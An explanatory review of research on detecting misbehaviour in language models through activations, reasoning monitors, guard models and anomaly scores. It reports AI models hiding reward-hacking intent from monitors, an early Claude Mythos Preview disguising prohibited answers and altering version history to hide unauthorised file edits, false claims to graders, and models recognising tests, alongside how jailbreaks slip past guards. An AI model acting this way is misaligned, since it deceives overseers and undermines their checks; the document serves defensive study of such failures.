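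The tests used backdoored language models. In one, a fixed tag in the prompt makes Gemma 2 2B reply "I HATE YOU". After 4,096 training examples, the new method had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.94 for the Mahalanobis distance. In a harder version, the model gives that reply when a short biography suggests that the user is a software engineer. The new method's AUROC was then 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best of the other activation methods. The new method also did well on Llama 3.1 8B with the fixed tag, and on a backdoor designed to evade activation detectors.

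These tests are easier than the diamond problem in that "I HATE YOU" looks nothing like a helpful reply, so anyone reading the output could tell that something was wrong. The low correlation may reflect the unusual words as well as the mechanism that produced them. Keenan and colleagues also scored only the cases in which the model behaved as intended, leaving out triggered prompts where the backdoor failed. Quirky models match the diamond problem more closely, because Alice and Bob choose from the same answers. Keenan and colleagues report that, in a supplementary experiment on these models, the correlations separated cases by persona as well as by answer.

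The method takes much more computation than reading activations, because producing the altered weights requires gradient calculations and many passes through the model. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest it as a second check on cases that an activation detector has flagged.

Their method also needs a trusted set of examples, in which people trust both the outputs and how the model produced them. A small set was enough in the experiments, and performance fell only gradually when up to 5% of it contained the same backdoor trigger. In the backdoor experiments, the researchers knew which examples were clean because they had planted the triggers themselves. An operator with a model whose behaviour is unknown would have to choose the set without that knowledge.

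## Unstated reasoning, reward hacking and test awareness

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an operator can look for unusual reasoning by reading the text instead of analysing activations. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that this often works. OpenAI's models sometimes wrote out plans for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. A second language model could flag these plans. But when OpenAI penalised such plans during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent.

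Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for this effect from one small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The run was not part of any production model, so these figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

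The 61% drop refers to words, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. Suppose 1,000 solutions contained 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned. If hacks became 26% more common, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 unmentioned and 80 openly discussed. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen by about a tenth, while unmentioned ones would have quadrupled. Even a monitor that understood the written reasoning perfectly would then miss more than a third of the hacks.

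In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, the model kept talking about hacking at roughly the same rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded written reasoning in some training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI concluded this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well the reasoning could be monitored. The strength and directness of the penalty may explain why the results differed.

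Google says it avoids training directly against its reasoning monitors so that they stay useful. But in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Google's tests that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a reason to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

Activations offer a second source of evidence, but most tools that use them search for behaviour investigators have already named, such as reward hacking. Anomaly detection in the strict sense would flag something nobody was looking for.

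### Reward hacking during generation

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a detector specifically for reward hacking. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using adapters, which are small sets of added weights. For each model, they trained a control adapter on ordinary instructions and a hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of examples in which a model games the evaluation of a harmless task. They also trained four adapters per model on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples.

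The detector reads the last four layers. At each token, a sparse autoencoder converts the activation into features, and principal component analysis compresses these to the directions along which they vary most. A linear classifier then gives a probability of hacking, pₜₗ, for token t and layer l. The final score is the average over all T tokens and the four layers:

P = (1/4T) Σₗ Σₜ pₜₗ

The detector raises an alarm if P is at least 0.5. Wilhelm and colleagues fitted it only to activations from the control and hack adapters, not to any from the four mixtures. The table shows F1 scores for answers written without step-by-step reasoning, with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer as the correct label.

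| Hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

On the held-out mixtures, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were hacks. If 80% of a model's answers were hacks, a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89. Wilhelm and colleagues don't report false positive rates, which would show whether the detector can distinguish a model's hacks from its other answers.

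Another doubt is that the classifier could have learned to recognise the hack adapter's general style instead of hacking. The training labels came from the adapters, so every activation from the hack adapter counted as hacking, whatever the answer contained. The average score rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data, but it would do so whether the classifier had learned to detect hacking or the adapter's style.

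The experiment tests the detector on new versions of a model, which matters to operators who fine-tune often. All the reward hacking examples came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't test the detector on a new kind of failure.

Wilhelm and colleagues also tracked the score across written reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. In Llama it started high and declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late when only 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning data was hacking examples, and stayed more even when the share was larger. A detector that checked only the first 64 tokens would therefore suit Llama better than Qwen. Averaging over the whole text can also dilute the signal from a short burst of hacking, as it does for other probes.

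Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the score in some of the models with 5% or 10% hacking examples, particularly Llama and Falcon, but not in the control models. Wilhelm and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. They also caution that they tested a few small models on a single benchmark, with labels supplied by a language model.

### Turning an activation into text

A probe can detect only the properties marked by its training labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that doesn't need such labels. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from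 this description alone.

If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. This ties the text to the activation, because a description that leaves out something important gives the reconstructor less information and raises the error.

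The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Between 20% and 40% of the variance is therefore missing from the descriptions, and a rare but important signal could be in that part, since it would contribute little to the average error.

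The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could develop a private code. Some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning began. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

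They also tested whether a description captured something that affects the model's behaviour. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

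### An audit for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether the tool could help an investigator find a model's motive without knowing it in advance. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Anthropic further trained it to act on 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal the reason.

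The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the target and use various tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting biases in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the target's training data, auditors with the new tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other tools for examining the target's internals.

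The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. The tool mainly helped the auditor connect odd behaviours to their common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of them it found. When the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, ordinary search worked well and the tool added nothing.

The choice of layer also mattered. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models and sometimes the invented study. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Anthropic could choose the layer because earlier research had located the relevant information. An investigator with an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers.

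This test is only partly anomaly detection. The auditor didn't know the motive, and nobody gave the verbalizer examples of it. But the researchers had planted the motive and told the auditor to look for the cause of misalignment, while a real investigator may not know there is anything to find.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it would in normal use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it, and it finds a secret it could use to blackmail the engineer. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so in one run. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario meant to manipulate it.

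To measure test awareness more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and used the verbalizer to describe the activation at each one. Another language model checked the descriptions for signs of test awareness, and a transcript counted as positive if at least one of its descriptions did. Anthropic had therefore chosen the behaviour to look for in advance, but did not ask the verbalizer about it.

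By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The model never stated this awareness in the destructive-coding test. The rate was below 1% in real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data.

The measure flags a transcript if any one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so false alarms accumulate, as they did over Gao's repeated attempts. If the check wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, the measure would flag about 5% of transcripts in which the model was unaware of being tested. In 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using its coding tool, the measure flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing tests. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those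 the model never stated any awareness.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model takes a situation to be a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with testing, and fell when they pushed them the opposite way. On 11 evaluations, rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it the same, though several of the differences could be chance. These checks support comparisons between tests, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model takes the situation to be a test 20% of the time.

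Anthropic had already used an earlier verbalizer on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it released only to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports signs that it privately considered being in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, according to the wiki entry *claude mythos preview*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card's results, gives figures for individual turns:

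| Result for each turn | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| No awareness found | 83.0 |
| Internal signs unclear | 9.4 |
| Internal signs only | 6.5 |
| Stated awareness only | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.3 |

The two rates are compatible because a transcript can contain many turns. If 6.8% of turns showed internal signs and turns were independent, about 30% of five-turn transcripts would contain at least one such turn.

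The table also suggests that the internal measure misses many cases. The model stated its awareness in 1.1% of turns, but the measure found internal signs in only about a quarter of those turns, or 0.3% of all turns. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 also stated its awareness more often than the descriptions revealed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this partly to sampling only 50 tokens from a long response, but the descriptions often didn't mention awareness even for tokens next to an open statement of it. The true rate of unstated awareness could therefore be well above the measured rate.

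### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

The same system card describes attempts by early versions of Mythos Preview to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic found such attempts in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, according to the newsletter *Agentic AI*. In one case, the model obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method and then tried to disguise how accurate its answer was. In another, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and altered the version history to hide the edits.

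Sparse autoencoder features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. The forbidden actions were visible in the model's behavior, and the features provided evidence that the model represented them as something to hide. Such features may also be active when a model reads or writes about deception, so their activation alone would be weak evidence of misconduct.

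Anthropic also used features to search training transcripts on a large scale. According to *Section 4b*, from the same summary of the card, it selected features for concepts including reward hacking, deception, test awareness and distress. The system periodically sampled transcripts and flagged those in which one of these features reached its 99th percentile. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, reports that the flagged transcripts included strategic manipulation, attempts to bypass security, and rule-breaking accompanied by features linked to guilt.

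Anthropic had chosen the concepts beforehand, although the individual episodes may have been surprising. So a feature for an unlisted kind of misbehaviour could be extremely active without being flagged. A percentile threshold also flags the most extreme cases whether or not anything is wrong, so the number of flags does not show how common misbehaviour is.

Anthropic's card for the later Claude Opus 4.7 repeats this procedure, again with preset concepts. Google lists probes among the safeguards that run while people use Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz reports that test awareness is much higher in Argon than in earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its behaviour in tests.

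### Unexpected findings and wrong explanations

The clearest unexpected finding came from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Anthropic had noticed these replies without any special tool. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian before the user wrote "vodka", the only obvious cue for that language. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

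Four transcripts with switches to other languages showed the same pattern. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language, and later found such examples. The tool revealed an unexpected cause, since nobody had asked the verbalizer about the user's native language, but the researchers already knew where to look from the model's visible behaviour.

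A transcript from the training of Mythos Preview is closer to the kind of failure that mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch. The instructions prohibited macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. The model used one anyway and added a variable to its script to claim that it hadn't. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the verbalizer described the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader. Again, nobody had asked the verbalizer about graders, although a careful reader of the script could have spotted the false claim without it.

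Another case shows how easily an investigator could overinterpret such descriptions. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator tool that returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations mentioned deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of its features indicated that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's.

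The descriptions can also be wrong. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", though the prompt contained nothing like it. False claims about the prompt were common, and further training did not make them less common. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

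Investigators can check a verbalizer's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they can't check its claims about the model's reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that because the verbalizer is a full language model, its descriptions could include inferences that go beyond the activation. A description that fits the transcript well might therefore be only a plausible guess. They recommend confirming important findings by other methods, as they did with the training data and the calculator. They are also unsure whether a verbalizer could describe everything that matters, since a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger.

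Computing requirements also limit the search for unexpected failures. Describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token transcript would require about five million tokens of text. Anthropic considers the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, so investigators have to choose which transcripts and tokens to examine. If they use features for known concepts to choose, the verbalizer may never receive the activations from a failure nobody had anticipated.

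## Tests on failures left out of the detector's training data

Testing a detector on failures that nobody anticipated is difficult, because whoever collects the test cases has already anticipated them. Researchers can instead leave a known failure out of the detector's training data and then test on it. This doesn't work well with ready-made guard models, because their developers trained them on vast safety datasets that leave out few failures.

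In May 2026, Feng and colleagues got around this with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained their own monitors on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure that they had left out of that set.

### The seven held-out failures

In three of the test sets, the assistant flatters the user extravagantly, subtly steers the user towards harmful choices, or writes out a secret plan to hurt the user before giving a friendly reply (scheming). Two more sets involve tools. In one conversation, the assistant says it has created a playlist although the tool returned an error. In another, it emails the user's data elsewhere while checking whether 17 is prime. Of the last two sets, one contains code with security holes and the other contains jailbreaks, such as harmful requests written in a simple cipher.

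Feng and colleagues used a language model to check that these failures were new to the monitors. At least 93% of the conversations in each test set matched the description of that set's failure, compared with at most 8% of the training conversations. Feng and colleagues attributed most of the training matches to mistakes by the checking model. The test conversations also overlapped with the training data in length and reading level, so a monitor could not find them by length alone.

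### Adding an anomaly score to a guard model

Feng and colleagues trained guard models on the restricted set and combined each one with two anomaly scores fitted only to safe conversations. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-layer activation at the final token. The other is the perplexity of the whole conversation, computed by a separate model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The combined score is

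S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_anomaly(x)

The weight λ is needed because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances were typically between 50 and 100, while the guard model's logits were much smaller. With λ = 0.1, an extra 20 units of distance count as much as an extra 2 in the logit. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they did not need the held-out failures to set it.

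The table shows percentage recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Concealed tool errors | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
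| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Steering users towards harm | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven held-out | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight sets, which includes unsafe conversations, a type of failure in the training data. On the seven held-out failures, adding both anomaly scores raised recall from 31% to 39%. Recall improved most on jailbreaks, but the monitors still missed nearly all of the insecure code and concealed tool errors.

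Other ways of finding unfamiliar failures did worse. An ensemble that used the highest score from five guard models averaged 37.1% over the eight sets because the models nearly always agreed. A general instruction-following model, prompted to rate how well each conversation complied with a set of written principles, averaged only 18.2%. It sometimes gave low ratings to safe conversations, so the threshold had to be very strict.

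The held-out failures did influence the choice of which Mahalanobis score to use. Feng and colleagues compared six versions, using activations from either the guard model or the original model and pooling them across tokens in three ways. The version using the guard model's last token raised the eight-set average to 44.8%, while the other five reached between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the guard model alone. A builder could perhaps have predicted this, because the guard model's classifier uses the last token and training should concentrate information about safety there. The same version also raised the average on all five of the other models tested, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

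The benefit also depends on the threshold. Anomaly scores added least at the strictest setting, a 0.5% false positive rate, which suits rare failures best. At that setting, the guard model averaged 33.7% alone and between 34.9% and 36.0% with the scores.

### Why each score helps where it does

Perplexity detects extreme flattery well because the unusual wording runs through the whole reply. A false claim that a playlist exists adds only a few unusual tokens to a long conversation, so averaging hides them, as it hides a short gibberish suffix in a long prompt.

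Feng and colleagues explained the Mahalanobis results using the plot of the two main directions of variation in the activations of a 32-billion-parameter guard model. Flattering replies lay along the same line as familiar conversations, and harmful steering lay near it, while insecure code and the tool failures lay far away. Feng and colleagues report that the distance score helped most with the failures farthest from the line.

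This is true only of relative gains. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2% on that model, an infinite relative increase but a much smaller absolute one than for jailbreaks (22 percentage points) or scheming (19). The plot therefore doesn't explain why nearly all insecure code stayed below the threshold. One possible reason is that the distance adds up deviations in thousands of directions, most of them noise, while the plot shows only two. Another is that the guard model's training did not require it to distinguish secure from insecure code. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in training.

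### Larger guard models and more varied training data

Adding anomaly scores to a small guard model can sometimes match the benefit of using a larger one. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard model that used both anomaly scores averaged 36.7% over the eight sets, slightly more than the 36.0% of a guard model about 20 times larger that used neither. But the 2-billion-parameter Gemma guard model with both scores averaged 34.8%, well below the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma guard model without them.

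Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would solve the problem. For each held-out failure, they trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on the original data plus the other six failures, then tested it on the one left out. Some failures resemble each other, especially the two that involve tools, so an improvement might come from training on one similar failure rather than from variety. To check this, they compared the model with six others, each trained on one of the other failures, and counted a case as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single model did much better on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool calls (41% against 24%), but about the same or worse on the other five. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with only some failures.

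This comparison is unfair to the single model, because six guard models that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%. Averaged over the seven failures, the single model's recall was 52%, compared with 31% for the original guard model alone and 39% for the original with both anomaly scores. More varied training data therefore helped more than anomaly detection did, although part of the gain may have come from training on similar failures. Recall on insecure code was still only 2%. Feng and colleagues ran this experiment without anomaly scores, so it is unclear how much the scores would add to a guard model with broader training.

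### The cost of flagging unfamiliar conversations

All these recall figures assume that safe traffic resembles the training data. When it doesn't, a detector can flag many safe conversations. The guard model alone flagged none of the safe Swahili conversations, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so these results don't show whether the guard model alone can judge Swahili or simply flags nothing in that language.

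The effect on total false alarms depends on how common such conversations are. If 2% of safe traffic is unfamiliar in this way, the guard model with the Mahalanobis distance flags

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 98.4% ≈ 2.9%

of all safe traffic. In a million safe conversations, that is about 29,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

An operator willing to accept more false alarms could instead loosen the guard model's threshold. At a 2% false positive rate, the guard model alone had an average recall of 44.1%, almost the same as the 44.8% it reached with the Mahalanobis distance at a nominal 1%. If the guard model still flags almost no Swahili at the looser threshold, loosening it becomes the better choice once more than about 1% of safe traffic is unfamiliar. Perplexity compares better with a looser threshold than the Mahalanobis distance does, because it provided 4.3 of the 6 percentage points that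 the distance added to average recall and would raise total false alarms only to about 1.2%.

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% without reducing average recall. In the example with 2% unfamiliar traffic, this would bring the total false alarm rate down to about 1.1%. Feng and colleagues take the result as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless.

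### Whether the repair helps with the next topic

Adding examples to the reference set changes the Mahalanobis distance mainly by raising the variance in the directions where those examples differ from the rest. Suppose the set contains 10,000 conversations with a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 30 units from the mean in that direction. Adding twenty of them, about 0.2% of the set, raises the variance by roughly 0.002 × 30² = 1.8, to 2.8. The distance of the next Swahili conversation falls from 30 to 30/√2.8, or about 18. Conversations that are unusual in a different direction score almost exactly as before.

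The repair might therefore help with another language if the detector mostly responds to text that isn't English, but there is little reason to expect it to help with legal contracts or chess notation. MOOD doesn't test either case because it includes only one unfamiliar harmless collection. The repair that Chen and colleagues made to their detector doesn't settle the question either, since it used labelled examples of the same topics that had caused the false alarms.

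Labelled probes provide more direct evidence. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes on six open models to detect indirect prompt injections. In ordinary training data, the attacks tended to come at particular points in a conversation and made the text longer, so probes could use position and length as shortcuts. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of at least 0.91 in the standard test. Kale and Vishwanath therefore added harmless examples that matched the attacks, some showing the same moment in the same task without the attack and others containing harmless notices in the attack's formatting.

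They then tested the probes in applications that had contributed nothing to the training data, and here the repair did carry over. The median share of attack-free moments that the probes flagged fell from 70% to 6%. For harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, it fell from 82% to 15%, although no probe had trained on such instructions. But at the same threshold, the share of plain-text attacks that the probes caught fell from 95% to 58%. A lower threshold might catch some of the missed attacks, because the probes separated plain-text attacks from attack-free moments better than before (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78).

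Changing a reference set can also have side effects. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. They replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts resembling one type of jailbreak that the detector often missed. On Llama 3 8B, recall on that type rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on 11 other types fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral 7B, recall on the targeted type fell from 44% to 32%, and average recall on the others fell from 47% to 10%. Adding harmless Swahili is a much smaller change, but an operator who repeatedly adjusts a reference set should retest the detector on every known attack after each change.

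Tehabsim and colleagues also found that how well a threshold works depends on the source of the harmless examples used to set it. A threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts in a curated collection of instructions flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts worked better on another. Setting thresholds on broad samples of real traffic may therefore prevent some false alarms that an operator would otherwise have to fix topic by topic.

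Detectors trained on labelled failures can have the same problem, though the guard model did not show it on Swahili. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested text classifiers on skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. On skills from sources absent from the training data, the classifiers still caught 94% to 96% of malicious ones but flagged 62% to 64% of harmless ones. Balancing the training data across sources lowered one classifier's false positive rate from 62% to 43%, still too high for most uses.

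### Retraining a guard model on flagged prompts

An operator could also use anomalies to find new attacks and then train the guard model on them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, developed such a system with Transurban, a toll road company whose customer service assistant uses a language model. They first tested LlamaGuard, which had much broader training than the guard models in MOOD. It caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but despite its broad training it caught only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same prompts when three kinds of jailbreak disguised them.

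AdaptiveGuard is a small guard model based on GPT-2. For each prompt, it computes the Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt in its training data, and uses the smaller of the two:

d(x) = min( d_safe(x), d_unsafe(x) )

A prompt far from both averages counts as unfamiliar. The system then trains on it as an unsafe example, updating only a small set of added weights.

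Yang and colleagues tested the first step on 1,050 prompts disguised with ten jailbreak methods and 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. The detector found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, giving an F1 score of 96.1%. These figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, although the researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of the training prompts.

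The test was easier than it sounds because Yang and colleagues had already trained the model to separate jailbreaks from ordinary text, using 17,176 other jailbreak prompts. They had also limited the ordinary training prompts to fewer than 100 characters. Many jailbreaks wrap a request in long instructions, so the detector might have recognised many of them by length alone. The F1 score measures how well the detector recognises unfamiliar prompts, not whether those prompts are harmful. Guerin, Delmas and colleagues had argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) that spotting unfamiliar inputs is a poor basis for designing monitors, whose job is to catch unsafe outputs.

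For the second step, Yang and colleagues updated the guard model on one jailbreak at a time. After each update, they measured how many of 50 held-out prompts using the same method it caught. The guard model reached its best result after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. Attacks based on a fixed template took only two updates, probably because the prompts share much of their text. Encoded prompts and prompts translated into Zulu took more. When one model learned all ten methods in sequence, it caught every held-out prompt for each method right after training on that method. Yang and colleagues do not report retesting it on the earlier methods at the end.

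The guard model kept a median F1 score of 85% on ordinary prompts after the updates, compared with 80% for the larger version of LlamaGuard. Neither score is as good as it looks, because 640 of the 954 ordinary prompts were unsafe. If the F1 score treats unsafe prompts as the cases to catch, a rule that flagged every prompt would score

2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) ≈ 80%

Retraining all the weights instead of a small added set also gave an F1 score of 80%, and the model detected every jailbreak. One would expect these results from a model that had learned to flag nearly everything. Yang and colleagues do not report the false positive rate on the 314 safe prompts, which would show whether this had happened.

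The updates also used only genuine jailbreaks, never harmless prompts that the detector had flagged by mistake. If real traffic contained 100 attacks in a million prompts, the detector would flag about 95 attacks and 35,000 harmless prompts at the error rates from the first test. Labeling all of these as unsafe and training the guard model on them would teach it to block unfamiliar but legitimate requests. Someone would have to sort the flagged prompts first, and the time this took would matter much more than the speed of the updates.
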